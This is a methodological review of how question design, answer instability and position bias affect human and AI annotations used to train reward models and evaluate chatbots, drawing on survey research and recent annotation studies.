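Asking for the overall choice first prevents the other questions from influencing it, but the choice can then influence the scores. An annotator who has just chosen response A may score it higher on accuracy to justify her choice. The better order depends on which answer the developer needs most. If the overall choice will train the reward model and the scores are only for diagnosis, the choice should come first. If the developer wants annotators to apply a fixed list of criteria, scoring those criteria first reminds them to do so,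 and the influence on the final choice is intended.

A different annotator could instead answer each question, so that one answer can't influence the other. But two people would then have to read the same responses, and long chatbot answers take far more time to read than tweets. If one annotator makes all the choices first and gives all the scores later, no extra people are needed, but she still reads everything twice, and Kern's results suggest that her answers in the second round may be worse.

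## Unstable answers and missing preferences

A split-ballot experiment measures how changing a questionnaire affects a group's answers, but it can't show whether any one person would give the same answer twice. If an annotator would answer the same question with response A today and response B next week, a developer needs to know why before training on either answer. Political scientists have debated such changes since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues have extended the debate to RLHF.

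### Why people change their answers

The argument began with opinion surveys. Researchers interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) found that on some issues people switched sides almost as if they were answering at random. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the match should have worsened with time. Converse suggested that some people held a fixed view and the rest picked a side afresh at each interview. He later called these arbitrary answers non-attitudes.

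Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that weak questions caused much of the instability. Someone with a settled view may still waver between two options if the question is vague. Once he corrected for this kind of error, people's views looked far more stable. He also found that traits such as education were poor predictors of who gave erratic answers, which is hard to explain if uninformed people were the main cause.

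On a yes/no question that splits opinion evenly, a version of Converse's account would have 40 percent of people holding a fixed view and 60 percent guessing. A version of Achen's would have everyone holding a fixed view but giving the opposite answer 18.4 percent of the time.

| Pattern of answers | 40% fixed, 60% guessing | All fixed, 18.4% error |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers in two interviews | 30% | 30% |
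| Same answer in three interviews | 55% | 55% |
| Same answer in four interviews | 47.5% | 44.5% |

Three interviews are too few to distinguish the two accounts, and four are barely enough. Annotation offers a better test because annotators label hundreds of items. A developer can repeat many of those items and see whether the changes in their labels come from a few people, a few items or everyone.

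Zaller and Feldman offer a third explanation, that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. Suppose a person has seven reasons to say yes and three to say no, and answers from whichever one she thinks of first. She says yes 70 percent of the time, but if she is asked twice, her two answers match only 58 percent of the time. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to her leaning, even though the leaning is real. In a later paper, Zaller acknowledged that his best-known book overlooks less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

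How to handle unstable answers depends on their cause. Discarding labels makes sense if annotators are guessing, but a vague question needs rewriting. If each annotator sees reasons for different answers, collecting more answers per item would help.

### Different scores for the same chatbot answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets. One is PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers on a slider from 1 to 100. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people to chat with 21 language models. Up to four different models answered the first message in a conversation. The model the person had rated highest then gave two responses to each later message.

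Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly identical material. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of these pairs (19.9 percent). Only 65 of the 136 involved exactly the same response, and in 44 of those the same model had written both. The average gap in these 44 pairs was 35 points. One person gave a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

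They then sorted the 44 cases by what they thought lay behind them.

| Classification | Cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | Ordinary replies to greetings or thanks |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
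| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

The classification depends heavily on the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another, so they put all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic remarks in that group. They admit they can't observe what the raters were thinking. The pattern also gives little support to their main worry, about judgments involving values, because only four of the 44 cases involved values and they classified none of those as a non-attitude.

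The 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, because only cases with a gap of at least 15 points were included. Kirk and colleagues had already looked at another set of 44 cases without that condition, in which two or more models happened to give the same answer to someone's message. The median gap was 1 point and the average was 5.8.

Many of the answers that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as rated on different occasions probably appeared side by side. The same model wrote both answers, as happens in PRISM's later turns, and few people would type "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" in two separate conversations. Someone who sees the same answer twice may rate one copy and ignore the other. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of scores at exactly 50, where people had not moved the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print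 include a 50. In those cases the person most likely left the slider untouched, and an untouched slider doesn't show whether they had a preference.

The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4 percent of similar pairs, which fits poorly with the overall rate of 19.9 percent. It is much closer to the result of a robustness check in the same paper, where 54.9 percent of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues' totals imply that, across all opening messages, there are about 42,000 pairs of responses to the same message. The check therefore seems to have compared different answers to the same message, which the task asked people to score differently if they differed in quality.

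### The same request in different words

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for the harm that a helpful answer could do. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts. They found seven using an embedding model, which turns texts into numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. One researcher judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests.

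| Subject of the pair | Average harm, first version | Average harm, second version | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of the 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to one reactor prompt and 0 to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that such people had constructed a preference from the surface wording.

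That conclusion holds only if the prompts are equivalent, which is debatable. One of the app prompts rules out exploiting the flaws, while the other asks for detailed steps. Li and colleagues also used an AI model to write eleven versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two of them into the final list. Some similar prompts may therefore be versions written to differ in harm. Either way, the rewordings changed the material and not the question, so they don't measure an instrument effect.

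The comparison also lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how far the ratings would have moved if people had seen the same prompt twice. The averages for the app pair were almost equal, so the rewording did not push people in a common direction. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 17 points in each rating would produce the same 22 percent of large gaps. But with that much variation, only 46 percent of people would give two ratings within 15 points of each other, and the actual figure was 63 percent. Most people were fairly steady, while a minority changed their ratings a lot. That minority may have read one version differently or stopped paying attention.

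In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, but in 7.9 percent of 392 comparisons, people rated the milder prompt at least 15 points more harmful. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene in which children torment a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these reversals as non-attitudes because no coherent set of values would produce them, but they accept that confusion about the scale could also be the cause.

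They also ran their own small survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points, and the difference was significant for one pair. They report that about 13 percent of people, which would be two, moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. These results are hard to reconcile, because two people out of 15 could hardly shift the averages so far. The sample is also too small to show how common such shifts are.

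### Who leaves when a developer filters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed the average label substantially. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that unstable judgments bias the data towards leniency. If inconsistent annotators only added noise, removing them would make the labels more precise without changing their average much.

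However, their measure of inconsistency compares a person's ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. For each person and each type of harm, such as self-harm or loss of privacy, they divided the variation in ratings across prompts by the variation they would expect among randomly chosen prompts rated by the same person. A low ratio counts as consistent. But a careful person should rate prompts within a type of harm differently if some are worse than others.

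The ratio can also depend on how strict someone is. Suppose ten prompts are ordered from mildest to worst, and the 3rd, 5th, 6th, 8th and 10th concern self-harm. A strict annotator gives 0 to the first two prompts and 100 to the rest. A lenient one gives 100 only to the last two. Both apply a fixed rule consistently. The strict annotator gives all five self-harm prompts 100, so her ratio is 0. The lenient one gives four of them 0 and one 100, for a ratio of about 1.1. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to look inconsistent, and dividing by their overall variation only partly corrects for this. Some of the correlation could therefore come from strictness.

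The same problem affects the paper's most quoted result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Draws from the consistent half of the annotators gave a different label than draws from the whole group for 17 of the 150 prompts, and draws from the inconsistent half did so for 11. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two, or 28 prompts. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the label for only 17 prompts, or 11.3 percent.

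Even that figure needs a comparison with dropping half the annotators at random, because PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline prompts, for which a small change in the group of annotators can change the majority label. If the ratio partly measures leniency, the filter also removes lenient annotators, which makes the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

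### Inattention and better models of noise

Inattention is a simpler explanation for the large gaps. An annotator who stops reading on one item in ten will spoil nearly one pair in five, because a lapse on either item spoils the pair. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently. They add that the gaps varied with wording and content, which random lapses would not explain.

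The reply would be stronger if it included separate results for the attentive annotators. In PluriHarms, the attention checks came in a questionnaire before the 150 prompts, so passing them shows little about someone's concentration on the 120th prompt. Variation with content isn't decisive either, because people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about abortion, and a technical prompt about reactors is easy to misread.

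Another objection is that a better statistical model could absorb the noise. For example, a developer can give each annotator a reliability score, β, in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

If an annotator's reliability score, β, is 0, she chooses response A half the time whatever the responses are like, so her labels have no effect on the learned rewards. This handles pure guessing well, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes of inconsistency need different treatment. They say a developer should discard non-attitudes, rewrite confusing questions and keep genuine preferences, and that a single reliability score can't show which of these is right. They also argue that ordinary noise models don't fit inconsistency that is biased towards leniency.

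The first argument is more convincing, because the second relies on the correlation of −0.65. Suppose most annotators take "helpful" to mean complete, and one takes it to mean kind. Her answers are perfectly consistent, but they often differ from the majority's, so the model assigns her a low β, much as it would for someone who guesses. Yet her answers contain plenty of information about kindness.

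Ghafouri and colleagues open their paper by saying that annotators' responses often don't reflect genuine preferences. In the abstract on the conference website, which has a different title, they say only that the assumption that responses reflect genuine preferences deserves systematic examination. The evidence supports this more cautious claim.

### Instability is not disagreement

If 50 of 100 annotators choose A and 50 choose B, they may all be undecided, or they may be split into two groups with firm, opposing views. In both cases, a reward model learns to score A and B equally. Asking each person the same question again distinguishes the two cases.

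| Situation | Share choosing A | Same person gives the same answer twice | Two people give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two firm groups of equal size | 50% | 100% | About 50% |

Only repeated answers from the same people can tell these situations apart. Adding annotators would not help, because the first and last columns would look the same however many people took part. With enough repeated answers, a developer can split the total variation into variation within people and variation between them.

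In the few PRISM cases where the same answer to the same message was rated more than once, ratings varied far more between people than within one person's ratings. Kirk and colleagues found an average range of 35.4 points when different participants rated the answer, and 5.8 points when one participant rated it repeatedly. These were small sets of mostly simple exchanges, and participants could see the identical answers together when they rated them, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Still, the difference suggests that much of the disagreement in PRISM does not come from individuals rating the same answer inconsistently.

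PluriHarms provides another sign that people differ in stable ways. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's ratings of 50 new prompts. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. If people were guessing, their past ratings wouldn't help predict new ones. But some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to use high numbers, rather than what she values.

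### What repeating and rewording can reveal

The cheapest way to check whether answers are stable is to repeat some items without telling annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for someone who answers consistently 80 percent of the time. This is precise enough to flag someone who may be guessing, but not to rank careful annotators.

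A rewording check asks about the same material in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject pairing a question about accuracy with one about accuracy and completeness, because the second adds a criterion. They also accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is more doubtful, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. A split-ballot experiment measures how far the average answer moves. Finding out whether individuals change their answers requires showing the same people both versions in separate sessions, and showing some people the same version twice as a baseline.

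The table shows what each check would typically find. The last column adds a check in which the developer defines the key term and asks again.

| What lies behind the answer | Same question again | Reworded question | Key term defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Changes at random | Changes at random | Still changes at random |
| Preference constructed on the spot | Stays fairly stable if the context is the same | Shifts with the wording | May become more stable |
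| A misread question | Stays the same | Stays the same unless the new wording rules out the misreading | Moves towards other people's answers |
| A real difference in values | Stays the same | Stays the same | Disagreement remains |

Repeating a question doesn't always show whether an annotator has a preference. An annotator with no preference who leaves every slider at 50 will pass the repeat check, and so will one who always clicks the response on the left, unless the developer swaps the positions. A "don't know" option lets these annotators say they have no preference, but they have to choose it. An annotator with a firm preference can also fail the check if they learned something between the two answers.

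A consistent misreading is harder to catch, because a repeat check compares an annotator only with herself. In the landlord example, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean kind will choose the warmer response B both today and next month. Her answers may be more stable than those of a colleague who tries to weigh completeness against kindness. Rewording the question as "Which response assists the user better?" probably won't help, since she can read "assists" the same way. A developer who kept only the most consistent annotators would keep her and might drop her colleague.

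Finding such misreadings requires evidence of how people understood the question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria. They also recommend differential item functioning, a statistical method that compares people from different groups who give similar ratings overall and looks for items that the groups rate differently. It can point to a word that the groups understand differently, but it will miss a misreading that everyone shares.

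A developer can also ask about the qualities separately. Suppose two annotators disagree about which response to the landlord question is more helpful. If both say that A is more complete and B is kinder, they see the same things in the text, and the developer can then ask which response would be better for a tenant who needs the deposit back. If they now agree, they had probably read "helpful" differently. If one still prefers B because she thinks a frightened tenant needs reassurance before legal steps, she has understood the question but disagrees about what the tenant needs, and rewriting the question again would only hide that disagreement.

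## How much variation the instrument adds, for human and AI annotators

Repeating a question can expose annotators who waver, but not an effect that pushes every answer the same way each time. Collecting more labels doesn't expose it either. Suppose half of all tweets contain offensive language, and one version of the question raises the share that annotators report by 3 percentage points. The typical error in the reported share is:

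error = √(shift² + p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true share and n is the number of independent labels.

| Labels | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 30,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

Random mistakes cancel out as the number of labels grows, but the shift caused by the instrument stays in every average. The same is true of preference data. If a reward model learns different score gaps between the same two responses from answers to two wordings, collecting ten times as many answers to one wording only makes the estimate of that wording's gap more precise. Using more versions of the question would help, as long as their shifts aren't all in the same direction.

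Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a related limit when AI models score chatbots' answers. If a judge consistently favours one chatbot's style, adding test questions will not correct this. On MT-Bench, a common set of test questions, the reliability of scores from a single current judge could not exceed 0.80, where 1 means that scores reflect only real differences between chatbots. Adding judges helps if they favour different styles, but any shift caused by the scoring instructions would affect them all. Changing the instrument can also make the scores more reliable. Anand needed 3 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8 with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers, compared with 18 using a generic scoring guide on the same prompts.

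### Dividing label variation into its sources

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model of measurement error from psychology and survey research to annotation. They treat annotator i's tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t as a sum:

Y*_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The term μ_j is the item's true label, and β_j is how difficult or ambiguous the item is. The term ρ_i covers the annotator's lasting traits, such as strictness or lack of expertise, and σ_ijt covers passing circumstances, such as tiredness or a noisy room. A second formula converts the sum into the probability of a correct label.

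Some items have more than one defensible label. For these, Chew and colleagues replace the shared truth μ_j with a personal one, μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the stable difference between the annotator's reading of the item and μ_j. If two people read texts in similar ways, each should accept the other's labels more often than you would expect from their general strictness.

They tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. The table shows how much each source contributed to three outcomes, as standard deviations on the log-odds scale. On this scale, an item 0.74 above average has about twice the usual odds of an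 error.

| Source of variation | Label differs from the consensus | Annotator rejects her own earlier answer | Reviewer accepts an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Person who labelled it | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Person who reviewed it | – | – | 1.08 |
| Pairing of labeller and reviewer | – | – | 0.48 |
| Occasion | 0.22 | – | – |

The evidence is mixed for Chew and colleagues' conclusion that personal readings describe this task better than a single shared truth. By their test, the labeller and the pairing should matter much more than the item, but in the last column both matter less. Differences between reviewers were large, but a reviewer who rejects many explanations may simply be stricter. With only four annotators, the estimates for people and pairings are very uncertain.

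The two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same label. One score depended only on whether the label matched the consensus, while the other also depended on whether the explanation made sense. The figure for occasions therefore doesn't measure tiredness or distraction.

The model has no term for the effect of the instrument, and that effect can't be estimated from VariErr because the dataset doesn't compare versions of the task. If the instructions had led all four annotators to misread "contradicts", their shared mistake would have become the consensus, which the analysis treats as the truth. Chew and colleagues leave the effects of task design and order to future work. Estimating them requires using the same items in at least two versions of the task.

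### The same tweets under twelve designs

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, ran such a comparison with AI annotators. Seven language models labelled the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had given to people in five versions of the task. Reiter and colleagues combined three design choices into 12 designs:

- The model judged offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, or together with one or the other first.
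- It received one tweet at a time or six.
- It gave only labels, or also stated its confidence in each label as a percentage.

The definitions stayed the same throughout. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each category.

The median kappa (agreement beyond chance) between a model's labels fell from 0.91 when it repeated the same design to 0.76 when the design changed. Random variation between runs explains little of the drop, because the second comparison used each model's most common label from its three runs. The table shows average agreement for each model, and how many percentage points its labels rose or fell when it received six tweets at once.

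| Model | Agreement, same design | Agreement, different designs | Six at once: offensive language | Six at once: hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | −0.1 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | −4.5 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | −5.9 | −0.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | +0.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | −5.3 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | −5.5 | +8.8 |
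| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | −20.0 | +11.0 |

Llama 4 was the most repeatable model but only about average in consistency when the design changed. Batching six tweets together led three models to apply the hate speech label more often and four to apply it less often, so no single correction would work for all of them.

These shifts make the usual margin of error misleading. The next table shows the 95 percent margin of error for the estimated share of tweets in each category as more sources of variation are included.

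| Sources included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 3,000 tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Also task design | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent across all combinations of model and design. Varying the wording could have widened the range, but Reiter and colleagues did not do so. They also did not train any models on the labels, so the study doesn't show how much of this variation a trained model would reproduce.

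### Are models more sensitive than people?

The share of tweets in each category varied more across designs for the models than for people. The standard deviation for the models was 5.6 percentage points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 across the five human versions. All four figures are well above the simple sampling error for 3,000 items, which is 0.8 to 0.9 points. Sampling error is only a reference for scale here, because every version used the same tweets and the choice of tweets therefore can't explain differences between them.

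Some of the human variation is due to chance, because different people worked on each version. If annotators' personal rates of calling tweets offensive had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), groups of about 183 people would differ by around 1.5 points by chance. The design would then contribute about 3.0 points instead of 3.3. Repeated runs of the models differed by only about 0.4 points.

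However, the models were tested with design changes that people were not. No human version asked for confidence scores, so Reiter and colleagues also calculated the models' variation across the six designs that didn't ask for them. That variation was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures. Those six designs still included batches of six tweets, which the human versions did not.

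The comparison also depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent of the seven models. By a rough calculation from the average effect of each design choice, it accounts for about two-thirds of the models' variation in offensive language and about half in hate speech. Without it, the standard deviations would be about 3.0 and 3.8 points, close to the human ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, they would be about 1.5 and 2.0. These estimates are somewhat too low because the calculation ignores how design choices combine. For all seven models, it gives 4.8 and 5.0 points, compared with the reported 5.6 and 5.7. Still, the estimates suggest that a strong model may be no more sensitive to design than a crowd of people.

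The human majority labels agreed less across versions (0.48 to 0.74) than the models' labels did (median 0.76), yet the overall human shares moved less. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall share. If a new design changes 300 of 3,000 labels from "no" to "yes", the share of "yes" labels rises by 10 points, but if half of the 300 change each way, it stays the same. Human labels probably contain more changes that cancel out, since each version had different annotators with different quirks.

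### Why testing on people doesn't predict the models

Asking both questions together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' by 2.7 points. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a pretest on people can reveal a confusing definition but can't show how a particular model will respond to a design.

The reversal is weaker evidence because the two tasks differed. People could tick one or both categories on a single screen, and an unticked box counted as "no". The models had to give an explicit answer for each category. Since people generally select more items when they must answer each one, some of the difference may come from the format. The 2.7-point rise also applies only when offensive language came first. When hate speech came first, as it did on the screen people saw, the average rise was 1.1 points, and two of the seven models gave fewer offensive-language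 labels.

The practical conclusion still holds, because one model's response to a change doesn't predict another's either. If GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4, both from OpenAI, respond differently to the same change, a test on people is unlikely to predict how both models respond.

### Replacing people with AI annotators

A developer who replaces hundreds of annotators with one model avoids chance differences between groups of people, but every label then reflects the same model's tendencies, much as if one person had labelled everything. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6 percent of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8 percent. Collecting more labels from either model would not show which figure was closer to what the developer meant by hate speech.

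Developers often compare a sample of AI labels with human ones before relying on the model. In Reiter's experiment, the result of that check depended on the design. Mistral Large 3's agreement with the human majority ranged from a kappa of 0.22 under its worst design to 0.60 under its best, and GPT-5.4's ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Batching cut the cost by about 76 percent, which gives developers a reason to switch to it. But a developer who has only checked the model on single tweets has not checked the labels it produces in batches.

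Repeating the same request is a poor substitute for testing another design. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge gave identical scores twice. This gave it a perfect reliability of 1.000, which would have been the same however bad the scores were. A repeated request may also return a stored answer instead of running the model again. In Anand's study, 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments at first came from a cache.

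A model's stated confidence is more useful, though Reiter and colleagues are sceptical of it. They point out that confidence fell by an average of 6.6 points for offensive language when tweets came in batches, and that asking for it raised the share of offensive-language labels by 2.3 points. But low confidence helped to identify labels that changed with the design. Given one tweet whose label changed and one whose label didn't, 93 percent of the time GPT-5.4 was less confident about the one that changed, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other models scored between 68 and 93 percent. Developers can therefore use confidence to direct human reviewers to doubtful tweets, but not to estimate how far the overall share would move under another design.

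All of this evidence concerns offensive language and hate speech, where annotators have to judge what counts. Labels with clearer right answers may depend less on the design. A fixed design also does less harm when a developer only compares groups of texts, if it shifts the labels for every group equally.

### Position effects in AI judges

Position is the best-measured instrument effect in pairwise comparisons by AI models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 AI judges pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge with no preference for either position would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, and Qwen 3 8B, a small model, by 19.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, so repeating items would not have exposed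 their bias.

In Anand's study, a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This difference is larger than the typical improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons of win rates, and about four times the average order effect in the telephone surveys that Holbrook and colleagues analysed.

The effect of response order can be small even with several options. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), GPT-5.2 ranked five responses at a time, shown in random order. If position had no effect, each position would have supplied the top-ranked response about 20 percent of the time. The actual shares ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 percent.

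Position effects also vary by task. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where it compared summaries, it strongly preferred the second position. Among the comparisons in which it did not choose the same summary after the order was swapped, it chose whichever came second 794 times and whichever came first once.

A model used as a judge can show no overall preference for a position and still choose differently when the order changes. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, asked two sizes of one vision model to pick the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts. The smaller model chose the first image 48.8 percent of the time, compared with the 27.8 percent expected if choices were spread evenly across positions. The larger one chose it 27.3 percent of the time, yet the image it picked still varied across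 three orders for 43 percent of prompts. Randomness is unlikely to explain this, because the software always took the model's most probable output. Order apparently shifted some choices towards the front and others towards the back, and these shifts cancelled out.

Keeping only the choices that stayed the same after reordering worked well for the smaller model. Its consistent choices had much better human ratings than random picks, and its changed choices were slightly worse than random picks. But the larger model's changed choices were better than random picks, so the same filter mostly discarded good judgments.

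How much these reversals matter depends on how the developer uses the answers. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI model chose the same winner in 98.6 percent of exact repeats, but swapping the order changed about 9 percent of its choices. Scores calculated from the two orders still correlated at 0.98. A developer who wants an overall ranking could therefore tolerate the reversals, but one who trains on individual comparisons would have the reversed choices in the training data.

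### High reliability under a single design

Human data can look just as reliable when no one has tested the instrument. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people compare pairs of chatbot answers that differed in where an ad appeared, then calculated a preference score for each of four positions. To check reliability, they split the 258 conversations into random halves, calculated the four scores in each half and correlated them. After a standard correction for using only half the data, the correlation for overall preference was 0.975 when the ads carried a "Sponsored" label and 0.966 when they didn't.

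When eight AI judges answered the same questions, swapping the two answers changed 31 percent of verdicts on average, and 24 percent for the most consistent judge. These figures can't be compared directly with the split-half results. The swap test changes the presentation and counts every individual verdict that changes, including changes to or from a tie, while the split-half test keeps the presentation the same and compares averages over many verdicts. The AI judges might also have scored well on the split-half test.

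Ratings can be highly reliable in each of two conditions and still differ between them. Annotators preferred the ad late in the answer when it had no "Sponsored" label, and after the end of the answer when it did. The label changed the material they were judging rather than the instrument, but a change to the questionnaire could also shift the results while reliability stayed high.

The questionnaire may have influenced the preferences. Just before giving their overall preference, annotators had to say which version showed the ad earlier. If this attention check made them give more weight to the ad's position in their next answer, it would have affected both halves of the data, and the halves would agree however strong the effect was.

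## Designing and testing an annotation task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot answers medical questions more helpfully than the old one, and plans to train a reward model on the judgments. In one item, a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back if I'm on blood pressure tablets?" The first draft of the task works as follows:

- The new model's answer always appears on the left.
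- The annotator scores both answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and empathy.
- She then answers "Which response is more helpful and accurate?" by clicking "left" or "right".
- A separate PDF explains what "helpful" means.

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test AI models, annotators compared coding answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, before giving an overall preference. The study offered a tie option and randomised the order of the answers for half of the assignments.

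### Deciding what to measure and who should judge it

The draft question is double-barrelled because it asks about helpfulness and accuracy together. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate qualities and deciding whose judgment should count for each. A pharmacist or doctor should judge the factual question of whether ibuprofen is safe with a particular blood pressure drug, but people without medical training can better judge whether an answer makes sense to a patient.

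The developer therefore splits the task. Pharmacists first mark each answer as safe or unsafe against a written standard. Annotators without medical training then compare pairs of answers marked safe and choose the more helpful one. The pharmacists' time is expensive. The split also leaves the helpfulness data with no unsafe answers, so a reward model trained on it alone could give a dangerous answer a high score. The developer needs a second model, trained on the pharmacists' judgments, to catch dangerous answers.

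The developer still has to define "helpful", and decides that the more helpful response is the one that would leave a patient with a clearer idea of what to do next. This definition leaves out reassurance, which some patients value, so the developer can't later report that patients prefer the winning model. A broader definition might also be reasonable, but annotators can't apply either one consistently unless the developer writes it down.

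In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that annotation is a form of measurement and should start with an explicit definition of what it measures. One interviewee had raters score the draft labels for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the underlying theory before anyone used them. This check takes little effort and can expose a bad definition early.

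### Listening to annotators think aloud

An ordinary trial run won't reveal every misunderstanding, because people can misread a question without showing any sign of it (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004, *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*). In a cognitive interview, participants say what they are thinking as they answer, and the interviewer asks how they understood particular words.

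For the medical task, the interviewer might learn that one annotator always picks the answer that says "see your doctor" because she assumes the company wants caution, and that another imagines the patient is a nurse. The developer could then specify that the patient has no medical training, and that advice to see a doctor counts in an answer's favor only if it says when or why.

The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007) puts the usual number at 5 to 15 interviews per round. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, give a formula for the chance of noticing a problem at least once in n interviews:

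P = 1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of people who have the problem and d is the chance that the interviewer notices it when it occurs. The table uses an assumed d of 0.6.

| Share of people with the problem | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 40 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 72% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 46% | 71% | 92% |

Ten interviews will probably reveal a misreading that affects four people in ten, but have about a one-in-three chance of missing one that affects one person in ten. The less common misreading can still matter if it reverses the answer whenever it occurs. *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006) drew samples of 5 to 50 interviews from the 90 conducted for the study. Small samples missed some serious problems, and even samples of 50 did not reveal every problem.

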